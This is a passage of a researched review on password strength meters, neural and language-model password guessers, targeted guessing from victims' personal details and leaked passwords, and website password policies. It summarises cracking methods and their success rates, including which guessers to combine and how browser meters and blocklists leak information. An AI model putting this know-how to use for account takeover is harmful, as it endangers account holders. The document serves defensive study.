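| zxcvbn | 270 | 1,061 | 231 | 1,622 |
| Yahoo | 984 | 916 | 647 | 681 |

Each collection held about 3,000 passwords, so Yahoo's meter overrated a third of those in the eight-character set, while the network overrated about one in 18. The gap was widest where it mattered most, among passwords that an attacker would reach within 10,000 guesses. Of these, zxcvbn overrated 84 and the network 11.

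Because of this caution, the network also underrated more than a third of the eight-character passwords. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because a larger version of it helped set the correct answers. zxcvbn also used different word lists, and the team conceded that this limits what the comparison can prove.

### Did people choose better passwords?

*Design and Evaluation of a Data-Driven Password Meter* (2017), by Ur, Alfieri and colleagues, much the same team, tested the meter on 4,509 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants created a password as if for an account they cared a lot about, such as their main e-mail. Two days later, the researchers invited everyone back to log in, and 84% completed that part.

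By then the meter also gave advice. A neural network's score doesn't show why a password is weak, so the team added 21 hand-written checks for habits such as keyboard patterns or capitals at the front. The page showed a colored bar and up to three suggestions. On request, it also offered an improved version of the user's own password, such as "My123passwoRzd" for "Mypassword123". Some participants saw all of this, some saw only the bar, and some saw no feedback.

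When the only rules were a length of eight characters and a ban on very common passwords, people who got full feedback made passwords 44% stronger than people who got none. The 44% most likely describes how quickly passwords are cracked as the number of guesses grows, because the analysis used a method from medical statistics that treats the number of guesses a password withstands like the time a patient survives. It presumably doesn't mean 44% more guesses, which would barely slow an attacker. Written advice helped more than the bar alone, and removing the bar while keeping the advice made no significant difference.

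Under a stricter rule that required at least 12 characters of three kinds, the feedback had no significant effect. Ur and colleagues suggest that the rule had already pushed people to make strong enough passwords, or that the feedback wasn't much use for long ones.

Feedback did not measurably hurt people's memory of their passwords, but the strict rule did. Among those who tried to recall their password after two days, 75% succeeded under the strict rule and 81% under the lax one. People who got more feedback found the task more annoying and more difficult. The median participant without feedback deleted nothing while typing, and the median participant with full feedback and severe grading deleted nine characters. Only 1% clicked to find out why the meter had made a particular suggestion, and no more than 7% of any group accepted the improved password as offered.

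The participants' passwords protected nothing, and choosing one was their only task. Ur and colleagues acknowledge that customers hurrying to finish a purchase may be less attentive. The study also doesn't show whether people would stop noticing the meter after seeing it on ten sites.

### Refusing weak passwords

A site can also use the network to reject passwords below a minimum strength. Tan, Bauer and colleagues tested such rules in *Practical Recommendations for Stronger, More Usable Passwords* (2020), which reports two experiments from 2019 in which more than 8,000 people created a password. Every participant saw the 2017 meter with its advice, so the experiments measured the effect of adding a rule to the meter.

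Warnings alone left many passwords guessable. Among people who had to meet only an eight-character minimum, 6.3% chose a password that an attacker would guess within a million tries, and 48% chose one that would be guessed within 10^14. When the site also rejected any password that the network estimated would take fewer than 10^12 guesses, those shares fell to 0.4% and 13%. The share of people who found the task annoying rose from 28% to 44%, and the researchers looked for a less demanding setting.

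The second experiment compared a lower threshold of 10^10 guesses with two good blocklists. One held 555 million leaked passwords. The other held about 96,000 common ones and ignored digits and symbols, so it still rejected a banned password with "1!" added.

| Rule | Reached within 10^6 guesses | Reached within 10^14 guesses | Median time to create | Found it annoying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
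| 8 characters, large blocklist | 0.7% | 43% | 83 s | 33% |
| 8 characters, small blocklist | 2.0% | 40% | 97 s | 35% |
| 8 characters, threshold 10^10 | 0.5% | 32% | 109 s | 38% |
| 10 characters, threshold 10^10 | 0% | 25% | 92 s | 41% |
| 12 characters, threshold 10^10 | 0.3% | 20% | 95 s | 38% |

The rule should have rejected any password that could be guessed in fewer than ten billion attempts, but a few were still guessed within a million. The researchers scored each password by whichever of several guessers needed the fewest attempts, and the small network in the browser had evidently overestimated the strength of some.

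The threshold did about as well as the blocklists against online guessing and better against offline guessing. Tan and colleagues recommended combining it with a 12-character minimum for accounts that need offline protection. The longer minimum made the threshold easier to satisfy, with 22% of participants noticing a rejection, compared with 34% under an eight-character minimum. The researchers argue that the threshold is useful even for a site whose slow hashing protects its own stolen file, because customers reuse passwords on sites that hash them badly.

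Because the meter runs in the browser, an attacker can download the same network and skip every password that the site would have refused. Tan and colleagues found that this helps at first, but the benefit fades by the time the attacker has made about ten times as many guesses as were skipped. With a threshold of 10^10 guesses, the attacker saves one ten-thousandth of an attack of 10^14 guesses.

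That check did not cover an attacker who learns how people respond to the rule, because the researchers did not train a network on passwords created under a threshold. If customers favor certain ways of getting past the threshold, a later leak will reveal those ways. In the toy example, the customers who abandoned password A all moved to C.

Like CrackLib, a threshold applies to every new password once engineers have built it in, whether or not the customer reads the advice.

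### What later work has overtaken

Later networks have beaten the 2016 network at guessing passwords. Tan and colleagues had already trained a better one for their experiments, with the largest gains on passwords containing all four kinds of character. *MoPE* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divided passwords into groups by structure and trained a specialist network for each. This system cracked 11% more passwords than the 2016 design on average, and up to 39% more when the training data came from a very different population. But the 2016 design still did best overall in *MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt six generative guessers for a common benchmark. Only one newer model beat it on passwords of 11 or more characters.

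Strict character rules have lost their advantage. In Tan and colleagues' first experiment, an expert attacker would have cracked 48% of passwords within 10^14 guesses under both the plain eight-character rule and the rule requiring all four kinds of character. Better guessing and changed habits each explain part of this. In a 2010 study, 4% of people under a plain eight-character rule used all four kinds of character without being required to, compared with 48% in 2019, when the meter was on the page.

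The meter's accuracy has slipped too. Duan and colleagues graded 100,000 leaked passwords with their own meter and with one of the same size built to the 2016 design. The older design rated about 5,000 of them as needing more than a million guesses when the newer one rated them as needing fewer. The reverse happened for about 1,000. Duan and colleagues treat the newer grade as the true one, which is reasonable because the newer model guesses better, but it is not an independent check.

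Every guess number in these studies comes from a model, and may overestimate how many guesses an attacker needs. Blocki and Liu (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets*, found that even leading cracking models often need significantly more guesses than an attacker who partly knows how often people choose each password. Dividing by 300 leaves some margin for such an attacker, but Melicher and colleagues chose that number to match zxcvbn's rate of harmless errors and did not measure how much margin a site would need.

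## PassGAN to PassLLM: what newer generative models added

The 2016 network could both guess passwords and grade them, because it gave every string a probability. PassGAN, which Briland Hitaj and three co-authors introduced in 2017, can guess passwords but can't grade them.

A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains two neural networks against each other. One turns random numbers into strings, and the other learns to tell those strings apart from leaked passwords, which pushes the first to produce more convincing ones. This requires no handwritten rules about how people choose passwords, but the finished generator gives no probability for the strings it produces. Pasquini, Ateniese and Troncoso (2023), in *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines*, point out that attackers and strength meters both depend on those probabilities. PassGAN outputs plausible strings in no useful order, many of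 them repeated.

### The 51% headline

PassGAN got its widest publicity in 2023, when the consumer website Home Security Heroes announced that the model had cracked 51% of common passwords in under a minute. Password specialists replied that ordinary tools did just as well.

Simple arithmetic supports them. Most of these studies use RockYou, a 2009 leak of 32 million passwords from a gaming company. Corrias and colleagues found that about half of those passwords have seven characters or fewer. At ten billion guesses a second, a program with no model can try every string of up to seven lower-case letters and digits in about eight seconds. It would miss short passwords that contain capitals or symbols, but probably not many. Cracking time also depends on the hash function and the hardware, so the "under a minute" figure reflects the test machine as much as PassGAN.

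Comparisons at an equal number of guesses are more informative, and PassGAN does badly in them. *PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, 2026) reports that PassGAN found 2.04% of a RockYou test set in ten million guesses, while Hashcat found 4.65%. These rates are far below 51% partly because the test set excludes passwords seen in training. In tests by Corrias and colleagues, PassGAN recovered 12.36% of a RockYou test set in 500 million guesses, while the 2016 network recovered 60.47%. An attacker who switched to PassGAN from either older tool would have recovered fewer passwords.

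### Two weeks of computing or one working day

*Password Guessers Under a Microscope* (Parish, Cushing and colleagues, 2020) examines how much a compute-heavy model adds to simpler ones. It tests six guessers on hashed LinkedIn passwords from a leak of 174 million. The simplest guesser repeats already leaked passwords, most common first. It found 47.56% of the LinkedIn passwords before running out after 67 million guesses. A neural network of the 2016 type found 63.15% in two billion guesses, the best score for any single guesser.

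Combining methods worked better. After trying the leaked list, the team ran a Markov model from John the Ripper and an updated version of Weir's grammar, with two billion guesses each. This combination reached 65.04% in under eight hours without a graphics card. The leaked list followed by the neural network reached 64.88% and took more than two weeks.

The low-compute combination made about twice as many guesses, which matters little when hashes are fast to compute. If a site uses a slow hash function, the network's shorter list would save the attacker about half of the hashing. A site's choice of hash function therefore affects which guesser is worth running.

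Parish and colleagues advise administrators who audit their own users' passwords to start with leaked passwords and then combine guessers, and attackers can follow the same advice.

### Language models trained on leaked passwords

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, much as the 2016 network predicts the next character of a password. Rando, Perez-Cruz and Hitaj (2023) built PassGPT by training a model with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on leaked passwords alone. PassGPT guessed twice as many unseen passwords as the best GANs. It also assigns each password a probability, so it can in principle grade passwords too. In Corrias and colleagues' RockYou test, it recovered 48.85%, far more than PassGAN but almost 12 percentage points less than the 2016 network.

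PassGPT+, which Anand and colleagues published in 2026, starts from a version of GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary web pages. The idea is that people build passwords out of language, so a model already trained on a lot of English should start with an advantage. The table gives the share of passwords in a RockYou test set that each tool guessed.

| Guesses | PassGAN | Hashcat | PassGPT | PassGPT+ | Gain over PassGPT, in points | Relative gain over PassGPT |
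| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.38% | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% | 0.28 | 56% |
| 10 million | 2.04% | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% | 1.41 | 33% |
| 100 million | 6.73% | not reported | 19.37% | 22.53% | 3.16 | 16% |

The last two columns describe the same improvement, but as the number of guesses grows, the relative gain falls while the gain in percentage points rises. At a million guesses, PassGPT+ finds 56% more passwords than PassGPT, though both find fewer than one in a hundred. At 100 million guesses, the relative gain is only 16%, but it amounts to about three more passwords in every hundred. Site operators who want to know how many more accounts are at risk need the percentage points.

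PassGPT+ may have benefited from its head start in English, but this is unproven because it is also larger than PassGPT and was trained for longer. Anand and colleagues concede that they did not separate the three effects. They ran the test once, on passwords of at most ten characters, and did not include the 2016 network. If the 16% gain carried over to Corrias and colleagues' test, PassGPT+ would score about 57%, a little below the 2016 network's 60%. Trained on the 2009 leak, PassGPT+ still recovered 17.72% of a sample of passwords from a 2020 collection.

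The same team also tried a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators. With ten million guesses, it found only 0.03% of the passwords. A password guess fails if even one character is wrong, while an image with a few wrong pixels still looks right.

Zou, An and Wang (2025), in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, adapted larger open models, such as Llama and Mistral, to passwords. Without information about the person, their system, PassLLM, generally has a success rate 2.87% to 17.07% higher than that of its closest rival. These gains are probably relative, as is customary in this field. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Real-world Password Guessing Attacks via Bi-directional Transformers*, describe a rise from 34.20% to 36.37%, about two percentage points, as a 6.35% improvement. If the PassLLM gains are also relative, PassLLM would crack between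 41% and 47% of passwords where its rival cracks 40%.

PassGPT+ came without a strength meter. Anand and colleagues argue that their work can improve meters and blocklists, and they plan to release the code under a license meant for academic research and defensive auditing, though a license will not stop a thief from using it. PassGPT has about 85 million weights, more than 100 times as many as the 2016 meter that runs in a browser, so it would have to be shrunk drastically before a registration page could use it as a meter.

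### Guessing with the victim's details

The gains are larger and more worrying when the attacker knows something about the victim. A general guesser needs millions of attempts to get far, so a login page that enforces an attempt limit stops it early. A targeted guesser starts with the victim's name and birthday, or a password leaked from another site.

PassLLM guessed the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of ordinary users within 100 tries when it had their personal details. Zou and colleagues report that it beat the next-best method by 15.10% to 45.98%, which must be a relative improvement because the highest success rate was only 31.63%. The number of tries matters as much as the success rate, because the attack fits within NIST's limit of 100 consecutive failures. Large language models generate guesses slowly, which is a handicap against a stolen file of hashes but matters little when an attacker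 needs only 100 guesses.

A victim's leaked password can help an attacker more than the victim's birthday. The simplest attack, credential stuffing, tries the leaked password unchanged on the victim's other accounts. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) cites studies finding that 20% to 59% of people reuse passwords exactly and another 21% to 33% alter an old password slightly. Sites can catch exact reuse by checking passwords against known breaches, so researchers have concentrated on altered passwords.

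*Beyond Credential Stuffing* (Pal et al., 2019) describes a network trained on 1.4 billion leaked pairs of e-mail addresses and passwords to learn how people alter their passwords. In simulations it guessed 16% of accounts within 1,000 tries, even where the site blocked exact reuse. In a test on real accounts with Cornell University's security office, it could have opened 1,316 of the 15,665 active accounts whose owners appeared in public breaches, despite the university's defenses. That is 8.4%, about half the simulated rate. This is only one university, but the result suggests that tests on leaked files overstate the danger to a well-run site.

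Later models got better at guessing passwords that differ slightly from a leaked one. Given 1,000 guesses, Xu and colleagues' 2023 model found 98.5% of passwords that were a single edit, such as an added character, away from the leaked one, and 75.4% of those four edits away. It found almost none beyond four edits, and the researchers advised people to make new passwords very different from old ones.

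Li and Wang targeted those larger changes, such as a person moving from "Shark0301" to "Bear03", which shares few characters with the old password but follows the same idea. Given one leaked password, their model guessed a different password belonging to the same person within 100 tries in 25.40% of cases. For users they class as security-savvy, the rate was 10.26%. On average, the model found 18% more passwords than the two best earlier models.

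Exact reuse adds to the attacker's success rate. Suppose 40% of people reuse the leaked password and the model guesses the passwords of a quarter of the rest. The attacker gets into 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 55% of the accounts. Blocking exact reuse would still leave more than 15% of accounts open to the attacker, because some of the people who have to pick a new password will pick a variant the model can guess.

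Small general-purpose language models, at least, do much worse without special training. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave three such models a person's name, birth date, hobbies and similar details, and asked for ten likely passwords. The best model was right 1.34% of the time. The paper attributes the poor results to the lack of training on leaked passwords, which fits with PassLLM's success, but the evidence is thin. The models had about a billion weights or fewer, tiny by 2025 standards, so the result is not evidence about the most capable systems. The 20,000 people and their passwords were synthetic, so the test could not show how well the models predict real choices. The paper also gives two different scores for the same rule-based method, 21.9% and 33.07%.

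### Meters that take old passwords into account

An ordinary strength meter misses this danger. If a customer's password "Shark0301" has leaked, "Shark0302!" is a poor choice for that customer, even if few other people use it. Pal and colleagues tested strength meters on the passwords that their own attack guessed within 1,000 tries. The browser version of the 2016 network flagged 29% of them as unsafe, and zxcvbn flagged 9%.

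They published a defense in the same paper, a personalized strength meter that compares a new password with the person's leaked ones. It flagged 96% of the guessable passwords, and 99.1% of the vulnerable ones at Cornell. The full-size version was far too large for a web page, so they compressed it to about 3 MB with almost no loss of detection. The compressed version raised more false alarms, though, flagging 31% of the passwords that no targeted attack had guessed, compared with 20% for the full-size version and 8% for zxcvbn.

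This meter is a rare defensive model that is of little use to an attacker. It scores how similar two passwords are, but it has no efficient way to list the likely variants of one. Sending the personalized meter to every visitor's browser therefore helps attackers less than sending the 2016 network would. PassGAN has the opposite limitation, because it can generate guesses but has no efficient way to score a given password.

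Getting the old passwords is harder. When a customer changes a password, the page asks for the current one anyway, so the meter can compare the two. At registration, the site must take the risk of either sending a stranger's leaked passwords to the browser or having the browser send the proposed password to the server. A password manager could compare the passwords on the customer's own device, although its users can let it choose random passwords instead. Pal and colleagues also left open how to explain the rejection to a customer who has never heard of the leak.

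Xu and colleagues built a hybrid meter in 2023 directly from their attack models. It marks the characters that add least to a password's strength, and it warns when an attacker could get from a leaked password to the new one within 1,000 guesses. For example, "p@ssw0rd123" takes 825 guesses from "p@ssw0rd". A third part, which runs on the site's server, works out the word underlying a password so that the site can check whether that word has leaked. The guessing models run in roughly a tenth of a second or less, but the two in the browser take up about 37 MB, compared with less than 1 MB for the 2016 meter. The attacker doesn't have to fit a model into a web page, so every increase in size is a bigger problem for the defender.

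### A model that adjusts itself to the site

Password habits differ between countries, so a model trained on one country's passwords performs badly on another's. Corrias and colleagues found that the 2016 network guessed 18.71% of a test set from the Chinese site Taobao when trained on the mostly English RockYou passwords, and 45.53% when trained on other Taobao passwords. A meter trained on English passwords will likewise overrate passwords that are unusual in English but common in Chinese. In March 2026, *Multilingual AI-Driven Password Strength Estimation with Similarity-Based Detection* reported that nobody had yet developed a password model specific to an Indian language.

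Administrators are badly placed to fix this. Pasquini and colleagues point out that they cannot legitimately see their customers' passwords, and that suitable leaks often circulate only on underground forums or behind a paywall. Criminals are less reluctant to use either source. Training a model can also take days on a graphics card, and a small site may have nobody who knows how to do it.

Pasquini and colleagues built a model that adjusts itself to a site. It uses customers' e-mail addresses, which give clues to their languages and what kind of people they are, to predict what sort of passwords they probably use. The adjustment takes less than a second and needs no further training. The researchers report that the model beats those configured by hand for a particular site. They also offer a version with a mathematical guarantee that the password meter reveals almost nothing about any one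 customer, so a site can publish it in a web page.

They also claim the best offline guessing results of the time. A thief who steals a file of password hashes often gets the e-mail addresses with it, and can use them to adjust the same model to the same customers. The defender probably still gains more, but only at sites that install the meter, since the thief could already have bought a similar leak and the administrator could not.

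### Passwords written by chatbots

Language models have also added a new kind of weak password, one generated by the model itself. Some people ask a chatbot for a password. Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, sometimes invent one while setting up a database, and the user may never see it.

For *Vibe Password Generation* (2026), the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. It got only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. The passwords were about 16 characters long and mixed every kind of character, and zxcvbn estimated that one of them would take centuries to crack. But an attacker who had put the same request to the same model would try the repeated password first, and that guess would match 36% of the sample. In Pal and colleagues' collection, the most popular password,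 "123456", belonged to 0.9% of users.

The 36% is rough because 50 requests is a small sample. Irregular also estimated the strength of a typical answer in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses needed. Claude's passwords had about 27 bits, or roughly 134 million possibilities, compared with 98 bits for random passwords of the same length. Those from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an estimated 20 bits, or about a million possibilities, compared with 120 bits for random ones. The 27-bit figure is probably somewhat low, because so few requests will miss many of the rarer answers, but that can't explain such a large gap.

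A language model favors likely continuations, but a good password generator must make every character equally likely. Raising Claude's temperature, which makes its output more varied, did not help because Anthropic caps it. zxcvbn overrated the model's passwords because it checks for words and common human patterns, and these passwords contain neither. A meter trained on people's passwords may well overrate them too.

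This weakness is easier to fix than most. A coding agent can call a proper random generator with a single command, and the newer agents that Irregular tested often did. The choice still depended on trivial details, though. Claude Code usually used the generator when asked to "generate" a password, but not when asked to "suggest" one. AI companies can correct that for all their users at once, without teaching anybody to choose better passwords. The correction would not change passwords that agents have already written into software, which Irregular advises security teams to find and replace.

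## Strength meters on real websites

By 2017 a site could install a tested strength meter for free, using either zxcvbn or the code the Carnegie Mellon team had released. Studies since then have found meters on about a tenth to a third of sites.

### Counting meters and blocklists

The best-known count is in *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices*, by Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan (2022) of Princeton University. They tried passwords on 120 of the most popular English-language sites and inferred each site's rules from which passwords it accepted. Narayanan had earlier worked on the attacker's side, co-writing the 2005 paper that used Markov models to crack passwords.

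The researchers checked whether each site refused common passwords, whether its meter, if it had one, estimated how easy a password is to guess, and whether people could choose their own mix of characters. Only 15 sites, or 13%, followed all the recommendations of earlier research. According to Princeton's summary of the study, 71 sites accepted all 40 of the common passwords the team tried, such as "12345678", and 19 more blocked fewer than half of them. Fifty-four sites still required certain types of characters.

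Twenty-three sites had strength meters, and 10 of those meters rewarded particular kinds of character without measuring guessability. *Most top websites are not following best practices in their password policies*, a blog post by the same researchers, describes meters that rate "Password123" above "bdmt7gg82nkc", which a password manager generated at random.

That leaves 13 sites in 120, about one in nine, with the kind of meter that had done well in experiments. Tan and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how this low adoption affects password security. In their first experiment, rejecting any password the network could guess in fewer than 10^12 tries cut the share of passwords guessable within a million tries from 6.3% to 0.4%. If only 13 of the 120 sites enforced that rule, and all had equal numbers of customers, the average share would be 5.7%. Even this small improvement is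 an overestimate, because most meters only advise users.

Alroomi and Li (2023), in *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, used a program to look for sign-up forms on the million most popular sites, try to open test accounts with carefully chosen passwords, and infer each site's rules from the passwords it accepted. The measurements date from December 2021 and cover 20,119 sites. Three quarters of these allowed passwords shorter than eight characters, and about 12% accepted single-character passwords.

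The password "123456" worked on 39% of sites, while 88% accepted a well-known leaked password. The second figure is higher because the program picked the most popular leaked password that satisfied each site's other rules. A site that rejects "123456" for having no letters may accept the next suitable entry on the same list. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, the first figure fell to 21%, but the second fell only to 84%.

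The program finished on only about one in seven of the sites where it found a sign-up page, so the sample leans towards sites with simple forms. Alroomi and Li checked some of the others by hand and found much the same weaknesses. They also found a meter on 11% of a random sample of 200 sites with sign-up pages.

In *Evaluating Password Composition Policy and Password Meters of Popular Websites* (2023), Lim, Kang and colleagues typed weak passwords into the sign-up pages of 100 popular sites. They found 22 meters, whose ratings differed widely. Fifteen meters rated the leaked password "Il0vey0u!" as "weak", two as "medium" and five as "strong". Only four sites rejected all ten leaked passwords. The true number may be higher, because the team did not submit the forms and would have missed any check that runs on the site's server.

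The newest academic count of strength meters covers forms for replacing a password. For *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update*, Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025) opened accounts on 111 leading sites between September 2024 and February 2025. They found meters on 30 of the 96 forms for changing a password and 27 of the 109 for resetting a forgotten one. Many of these meters still scored passwords by length and kinds of character.

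| Study | Sites | Share with a meter | Weak passwords accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues, 2022 | 120 | 19% | 59% of sites accepted all 40 tried |
| Alroomi and Li, 2023 | 20,119 | 11% of 200 checked by hand | 88% accepted a popular leaked password |
| Lim and colleagues, 2023 | 100 | 22% | 34% accepted all 10 tried |
| Krause and colleagues, 2025 | 111 | 31% of change forms, 25% of reset forms | not reported |

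Meters may have become more common since 2022, but the samples and the forms differ too much to be sure. The counts conflict with a common assumption in the research literature. *No Single Silver Bullet* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2023), which rated the accuracy of 12 meters, starts from the premise that "nearly every respectable web service" has one.

### What a meter gives away

A site that installs a strength meter gives attackers some information. In *On the Account Security Risks Posed by Password Strength Meters*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2025) surveyed 11 meters and found two kinds of leak.

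Five of the meters, including the 2016 neural network, were trained on real passwords. A model tends to give a password from its training data a somewhat higher probability than a similar password outside that data, and anyone can download a meter that runs in the browser and study it for as long as they like. The researchers estimate that an attacker could recover between 10,000 and 100,000 training passwords with high confidence. Grammar-based meters leaked the most, and neural networks leaked the least.

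How much this helps an attacker depends on where the training data came from. Many models learn from old leaks that criminals already have, so the attacker gains little. If an organization trained a meter on its own users' passwords, the meter should be more accurate for those users, but it might expose passwords that had never leaked, including some that would help identify their owners. Xu and colleagues give the example of "Alice1997", which probably belongs to someone called Alice who may have been born in 1997.

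Three other meters have public blocklists. The list has 10,183 entries in the KeePass password manager's meter, 47,023 in zxcvbn and 87,144 in Carnegie Mellon's 2017 meter. An attacker who knows that a site refuses these passwords can skip them.

To measure the advantage, the team simulated the targeted attack that Pal and colleagues studied, in which the attacker already knows one of the victim's passwords. The table shows the share of accounts that the attacker opened on sites using zxcvbn, in the first of two collections of leaked passwords.

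| Guesses per account | Without the blocklist | With the blocklist | Gain, in points | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8.80% | 9.02% | 0.22 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 10.61% | 11.23% | 0.62 | 5.84% |
| 100 | 15.20% | 15.25% | 0.05 | 0.3% |

The researchers' headline figure, 5.84% more accounts guessed within 10 tries, is the relative gain in the middle row. On a site with 100,000 such customers, an attacker would break into about 620 accounts on top of 10,610. The gain almost disappears by 100 tries, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that skipping refused passwords helps an attacker only early on. In the second collection, the share of accounts guessed within 10 tries rose less, from 11.60% to 11.78%.

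The simulation also makes some generous assumptions, and Xu and colleagues call its scenario idealized. They had no leaked passwords from sites that use these meters, so they took ordinary leaks and deleted every password on the blocklist. This assumes that the meter rejects those passwords, although sites mostly use meters to give advice. It also leaves out people who would have picked a similar password after their first choice was blocked.

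With the 2017 meter's blocklist and the second collection, the informed attacker did slightly worse than the uninformed one at 10 guesses (11.52% against 11.73%). This is hard to explain, because skipping guesses that can't succeed should never hurt the attacker. Something besides the blocklist evidently changed between the runs and shifted the result by about as much as several of the reported gains. Knowing the blocklist probably helps at around 10 guesses, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

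Even the largest gain looks modest compared with the guessing that a blocklist prevents. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the share of passwords guessable within a million tries was about two-thirds lower with a small blocklist than with only a length rule. The comparison is rough because it draws on separate experiments and concerns an attacker who knows nothing about the victim. Still, a site that dropped its blocklist for fear of the leak would almost certainly end up less secure.

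Xu and colleagues suggest keeping the blocklist on the site's server, where the site can cut an attacker off after a few queries. But a server that grades every keystroke learns more about the password than it should, which is the problem browser-based meters solved. The researchers propose cryptographic protocols that let the browser and server compare a password with a list without revealing either, and leave the overhead of these protocols to later work. A site could also check the blocklist once, when the customer submits the form, since its server receives the password then anyway.

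For models, the researchers recommend training on artificial passwords or adding mathematical noise, as Pasquini and colleagues did for their self-adjusting meter. With neural networks, an easier measure is to raise the temperature, which evens out the probabilities. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 cut the share of the 2016 network's training passwords that the researchers could identify from 44% to 21% on one collection and from 12% to 6% on another. It helped much less with the other neural meter they tested, where the share fell from 34% to 30% on one collection and rose from 52% to 54% on the other.

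### Why sites lag

The leaks are unlikely to explain the low adoption, since sites were neglecting meters well before anyone measured the leaks. The software is free, so price doesn't explain much either.

Many sites' password rules come from the defaults of the software they run on. Alroomi and Li found that 38% of the sites they studied had a minimum length of five characters. Of the 500 such sites they examined, 85% ran on Shopify, a service that hosts online shops, and Shopify's support staff confirmed that five was the default. Shopify's default was therefore the minimum for roughly a third of all the sites in the study. The researchers pointed out that raising it to eight would bring those shops into line with modern guidance on length. WooCommerce, another popular shop package, set no minimum unless the owner added one.

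Sahin, Al Roomi and colleagues, in *Investigating the Password Policy Practices of Website Administrators* (2023), asked 11 American administrators how they had chosen their rules. Their sites ranged from about 100 users to more than a million. According to Georgia Tech's summary, some kept their software's defaults, some avoided strict rules for fear of annoying users and getting reset requests, and some had not heard that the guidance had changed. Changing an established rule also meant technical work and complaints. The researchers acknowledge that 11 interviews can't show how common each reason is.

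The fear of annoying people has some basis. In Tan and colleagues' first experiment, the rule that nearly eliminated easily guessed passwords also annoyed many more people. Shops have reason to care, because they can see when a customer abandons a registration form but may never learn that an account hijacking started with a weak password.

Part of the loss also falls on other people. Alroomi and Li summarize two studies from 2010 on this point. Florêncio and Herley compared 75 American sites and found that those with more to gain commercially from their visitors tended to have weaker password rules. Bonneau and Preibusch examined 150 sites and argued that lax sites harm careful ones because people reuse passwords. If a shop lets a customer register with "123456" and the same password opens the customer's e-mail, the shop does not bear the damage to the e-mail account.

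When a site tightens its rules, the change affects only new passwords unless the site forces everyone to choose again, which customers resent. This is one more reason for an administrator to leave the rules unchanged.

Lee and colleagues guessed that password rules may reassure customers without protecting them, that auditors may still recommend outdated practices, or that sites may have moved their attention to other protections, such as codes sent by text message. The last possibility would make some of the lag reasonable. Amazon let Lee and colleagues set the password "11111111" and appeared to accept all ten of the leaked passwords that Lim and colleagues tried, but it may catch intruders by other means. These studies measured how many sites leave out a recommended protection, but none counted hijacked accounts, so how much harm results is unknown from them.

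### Making a guess worth less

Several defenses work even when the customer chooses a weak password. NIST's current rules, the fourth revision of SP 800-63B, completed in 2025, combine some of them. A password must now have at least 15 characters if it is an account's only protection, or eight if the site also asks for a second proof of identity. Besides the blocklist requirement and the ban on character rules described earlier, the revision forbids sites to make people change passwords on a schedule, but requires a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

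These rules bind US federal agencies but are voluntary for other organizations. Only about 10% of the sites in Alroomi and Li's data required at least ten characters. Nord Security's *New NordPass research* (2025) found that none of the world's 1,000 most visited sites fully followed either NIST's standards or Nord Security's own. Nord Security sells a password manager and benefits from bad news about passwords, but academic studies have also found poor compliance. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) reports that scheduled password changes and required character types were still widespread among 135 American and Canadian colleges, years after NIST began advising against both.

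A site that stops accepting guesses after a few failures protects every customer, including those with poor passwords. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies* (2023), Al Roomi and Li tested for such limits by repeatedly failing to log in to their own accounts. Only 24% of about 18,000 sites responded with some kind of limit. The share was 33.6% among those in the 10,000 most popular. Their program had failed on about half of the sites where it had an account, but when the researchers tried ten of those by hand, they found limits on three, a similar rate. On a site with no limit, a targeted guesser like PassLLM can keep going past 100 guesses.

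The same study found 43 sites that e-mailed the researchers their existing password during a reset. A site can do that only if it stores passwords in a form it can read back, so a thief who copies its password file doesn't need to guess them.

Sites can use Have I Been Pwned, a service created by the security researcher Troy Hunt, to check whether a password has leaked without keeping their own list or disclosing the password. The site hashes the password and sends only the first five characters of the hash. The service returns the rest of every leaked hash that starts with those characters, and the site looks for a match itself. There are 16^5, or 1,048,576, possible five-character prefixes, so with the 555 million leaked passwords on Tan and colleagues' longer list, each query would return about 530 candidates. The service could not tell which of them, if any, the customer had typed.

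Krause and colleagues found an effective check of this kind on only one of the 96 change forms and one of the 109 reset forms. They may have missed some because they opened their accounts with random passwords, which would not trigger a silent check.

All the major browsers now warn people whose saved passwords turn up in a breach. A few companies therefore do the checking, but each user still has to act on the warning. *The 23andMe Data Breach* (2025) cites a study of a Google browser extension in which 26% of the people it warned changed their passwords, making about 83,000 changes. This implies that the extension issued about 320,000 warnings, of which about 237,000 did not lead to a new password.

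Websites make changing a password harder than it needs to be. Krause and colleagues needed two to six steps to find the form, most often three. Only six of the 111 sites supported a proposed standard that would help a browser or password manager find it. Dashlane, a password manager, launched a one-click password changer in 2014 and abandoned it in 2022 because it broke whenever sites altered their forms. Only eight of the 96 sites told the researchers that changing the password would log out every device, so on the others an intruder who was already logged in might have been able to stay logged in.

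When a site uses a second factor, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, a correct guess is not enough to open the account. Only a minority of businesses in the UK figures cited earlier had adopted one, and the study of 135 colleges found second factors widespread there but not universal. Some sites ask for a code only when a login looks unusual. Krause and colleagues were asked for e-mailed codes on 19 of 96 sites and texted codes on two. Customers don't have to switch on such a check, so it covers people who would never read a meter.

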